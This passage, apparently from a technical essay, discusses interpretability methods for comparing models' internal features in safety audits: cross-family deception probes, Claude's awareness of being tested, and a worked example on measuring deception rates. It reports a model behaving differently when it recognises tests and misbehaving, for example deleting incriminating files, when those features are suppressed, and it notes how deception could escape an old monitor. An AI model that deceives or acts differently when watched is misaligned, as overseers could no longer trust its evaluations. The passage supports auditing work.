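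Ratings of what triggers a latent also agreed across models much better than ratings of its effects. The scoring system FADE rates how well a latent's label fits the text that activates it and, separately, whether steering with the latent produces what the label describes. The trigger ratings correlated at about 0.9, and the effect ratings at 0.37 to 0.46. An auditor could have some confidence in using a shared latent as a detector, but much less in using it to change a model's behaviour.

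### Deception probes across model families

No joint dictionary has produced a tested pair of deception features, but simple classifiers offer some evidence on whether one might exist. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, trained linear probes to distinguish lies from honest answers in one model and applied them to models from other families. The three models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, and the questions covered 24 facts from geography, science and history. The lies came from a prompt that set up a game of fiction in which the model had to stay in character and give a wrong answer.

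The models have different widths, so Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference activations from the same model. To get the references, Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral sentences through every model. An activation's code is its list of cosine similarities to those 48 references. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't change these similarities, so a probe trained on one model's codes can be used on another's.

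AUC measures the chance that the probe scores a random lie higher than a random honest answer, and guessing would give 0.5. Across the six combinations of training and test family, the AUC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 and averaged 0.93. The average was 0.82 when the test lies also came from a different set-up, a bluffing game in which the model made up its own falsehood.

The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, which gave the probe an easy clue. Nyoma removed it by padding the honest prompts with neutral filler:

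| Models | AUC after padding |
|---|---|
| Qwen and SmolLM2 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Pairings with Phi-3 | Collapsed or reversed; from Qwen to Phi-3, it fell from 0.96 to near 0 |

An AUC near 0 is stranger than one near 0.5, because it means the probe still separated the two groups almost perfectly but mistook honest answers for lies and lies for honest answers. Filler changed Phi-3's codes far more than the other models', so it may have created a new problem while removing the old one. Nyoma leaves the Phi-3 result unresolved. The transfer therefore survived the control in only one pair of families, both represented by models with under 2 billion parameters.

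The probes may also have learned to recognise something other than deception, because both kinds of lie came from games and the honest answers to plain questions did not. The steering results also suggest this. When Nyoma added the deception direction to Qwen during eight honest answers, the model never produced a plausible lie. It produced fanciful text, such as "Harmony" as an answer about Mercury and "Snowfall" for Everest, as we might expect if the direction represents make-believe. Subtracting the direction during eight lies never restored the truth. The confusion may also occur in larger models. One of Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, has a section titled "Internal conflation of roleplay with deception".

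Even if a probe had a perfect AUC in two models, its scores could be on different scales, so a threshold that suits one model could flag nothing in the other. AUC depends only on the order of scores within one model, and Nyoma standardised the codes separately for each model before applying the probe.

### Awareness of being tested in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* provides the best evidence that comparing internals can help with a safety question, though only within a single line of models. The team wanted to know whether Claude behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. They trained one ordinary SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from Claude's later training, checked that the SAE worked about equally well on other snapshots, and used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model.

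This arrangement avoids most of the difficulties of pairing. Both snapshots use the same encoder and the same decoder vectors, in coordinates that one inherited from the other, so a change in a latent's average strength has a fairly clear meaning. (It can't reveal a feature for which the SAE has no latent, including one that appeared only after the SAE's own snapshot.)

On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, some of the largest increases were in latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. There was little change on ordinary documents. For one set of staged scenarios, the team measured the latents on the prompts alone, so the increase there can't have come from the model writing that it suspects a test. However, those scenarios closely resembled ones used in training, so the model may have learned to recognise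 that kind of scenario in particular.

The team then suppressed these latents and other directions related to fiction and testing. On 100 staged scenarios, Claude normally remarked on the test more than 80 percent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the directions reduced the remarks. Suppressing some of them also increased misconduct, including deleting incriminating files, to at most 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random latents of equal length reduced the remarks less and caused no misconduct. This control, which the persona experiment lacks, makes the causal claim fairly convincing for these scenarios. In tests involving financial crime, the same interventions caused no misconduct.

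The card also reports that suppressing the same directions increased misconduct more in the earlier snapshot than in the final model. If a direction's effect can change during one model's training, an auditor shouldn't expect it to be the same in Llama and Qwen.

For the comparison with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic turned to outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score $\ell$, and the team exaggerated the difference between the two models' scores:

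$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right)$$

With $\alpha = 1$, remarks about being tested appeared more often and earlier in text generated from the amplified scores. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no such remark, but the amplified version did. The method requires the two models to share a vocabulary, but does not require matching their features. It shows that the newer model is more inclined to make these remarks than the older one, but does not identify anything inside the older model that corresponds to the newer model's latents.

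Anthropic now routinely makes comparisons of this kind. The card with the section on roleplay also has sections on unsupervised model diffing and on monitoring chosen features. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that tests and real use seem largely distinguishable in its internal representations. The comparison with earlier models covers only what they write. A latent that represented test awareness in every generation would let the team compare the models' internal test awareness on one scale too, including in models that had learned not to mention it.

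### A missing latent and a missing concept

When a latent has no partner in a joint dictionary, the other model may still represent the concept. As Jiralerspong and Bricken point out, Qwen's exclusive latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party doesn't show that Llama lacks information about the party's positions. Llama might spread that information over several directions, represent it at another layer, or store it as facts that don't bias its answers. An auditor could do a basic check for this information by prompting Llama to write an editorial for a Chinese state newspaper.

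In the persona experiment, no single latent represented sycophancy, but a blend of shared latents made both models sycophantic. An auditor who searched the dictionary for a latent labelled "sycophancy" and found none would have been wrong to conclude that the models weren't capable of it.

The duplicated safety latents raise the same problem. Qwen and Llama each had exclusive latents for manipulation and for attempts to get around safety measures. The persona experiment, which used a crosscoder with the same settings, also found shared latents for both topics. An auditor looking for a manipulation feature would therefore have at least three candidates, and the labels alone don't show which two, if any, match.

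Each exclusive latent reads only its own model, and nothing in the training pushed latents from different models to agree. If Llama's manipulation latent and Qwen's fire on the same aligned tokens, that is therefore evidence of a common feature. The researchers could run this comparison for all six subjects they list as duplicated. It would take little computing and might recover some of the pairs that the dictionary failed to make.

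Mistaking a missing latent for a missing concept is most dangerous when it makes a model seem safe. Suppose an auditor knows how to monitor a deception latent in an older model but finds no counterpart in the new one. The new model may deceive less, or it may represent deception in a way that the old monitor can't detect.

### An invented example: deception at 0.2 and 0.1 percent

Suppose an auditor gives a small and a large model the same prompts and analyzes their answers with a joint dictionary. The dictionary has a separate encoder for each model, which is run on that model's own answers. (A standard crosscoder wouldn't work because its latents fire equally often in both models.) In this hypothetical example, a latent labelled "deception" fires on 0.2 percent of tokens in the small model and 0.1 percent in the large one. The auditor then has to determine whether the large model deceives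 half as often.

Text length may explain the difference. If the small model writes 100 tokens per answer and the large one writes 200, the same number of lies per answer gives the large model half the rate per token. The difference could also be due to chance. In 100,000 tokens from each model, the latent would fire 200 times for the small model and 100 times for the large one. If firings come in runs of ten, those counts represent only 20 passages and 10 passages, so a gap this size could more easily arise by chance than if each firing were independent.

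If the gap survives both checks, the large model may really deceive less. But its threshold may also be too high to register weaker cases. The large model may have split the feature, with one latent for lies told for gain and others for bluffing or leaving things out. Or the two latents may be poorly matched, and the large model's latent may respond to something else, such as villains in fiction.

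To separate these explanations, the auditor has to run both models on the same text, with the right answers known in advance. Imagine 1,000 statements that a speaker knows to be false and 1,000 identical statements that a speaker makes by mistake, with the surrounding story showing which is which. In the small model, the latent fires on 800 of the lies and 10 of the mistakes. The large model might give any of these results:

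| Explanation | Lies caught | Mistakes flagged | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold too high | 400 | 5 | A lower threshold catches 790 lies and flags 11 mistakes |
| Split feature | 400 | 5 | A lower threshold adds mainly false alarms, but two other latents fire on 390 of the missed lies |
| Poor pair | 150 | 140 | No threshold separates lies from mistakes |
| Less deception | 800 | 10 | The latent works equally well in both models, so the gap probably lies in their answers |

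In the first two cases, the original rates can be misleading. If the latent catches 80 percent of deceptive tokens in the small model and 40 percent in the large one, then rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent both correspond to a true rate of 0.25 percent. False alarms also distort the comparison, especially for rare features. If the rates of 0.2 and 0.1 percent each include false alarms on 0.05 percent of tokens, then false alarms make up a quarter of the small model's rate and half of the large model's.

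The fourth result would support the claim that the large model deceives less, but a latent for deception can also fire when a model truthfully describes somebody else's lie. The auditor should therefore read the flagged answers and a random sample of the others, and compare each with the answer the same model gives when it has no reason to lie. Suppressing the latent in both models would show whether it contributes to lying, provided that suppressing random directions of the same length has less effect. A second dictionary, trained from another seed, should give roughly the same ratio. If the deception latent is missing from that dictionary, the auditor can still test the next candidate with the 2,000 labelled statements, which don't depend on any dictionary.
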